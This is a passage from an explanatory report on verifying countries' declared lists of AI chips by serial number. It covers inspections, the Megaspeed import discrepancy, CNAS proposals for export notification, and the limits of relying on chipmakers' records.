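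If one chip's number were missing from the state's list, the state would have to account for that particular chip, which is harder than disputing an estimate. The gap wouldn't prove a lie, since the owner might have sold or scrapped the chip. Inspectors could also pick chips from the list and ask to see them. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately if states allowed access, with cameras to check that declared chips stay where they are.

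Comparing deliveries with site counts has already raised questions about one company. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI includes the other 50,000 in its list of alleged diversions, but its model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

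The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends two measures that would make such gaps easier to trace. The US government would require notice whenever a controlled chip was exported or changed owner, and chip designers would add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. Officials could then identify which chips had gone missing and which exporters were responsible.

A check of one state's list could still miss smuggled chips, because the chipmakers' records would show them as sold to another country. The verifier would also need that country's list.

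The makers' records would also have to be trustworthy. China would be relying on Nvidia, an American company, for much of the evidence about American compute, although TSMC's production records could provide a second source. The United States would have few records from outside China for chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make. Unless Beijing opened those factories' records, perhaps 550,000 to 955,000 H100-equivalents would remain largely unchecked by serial number.
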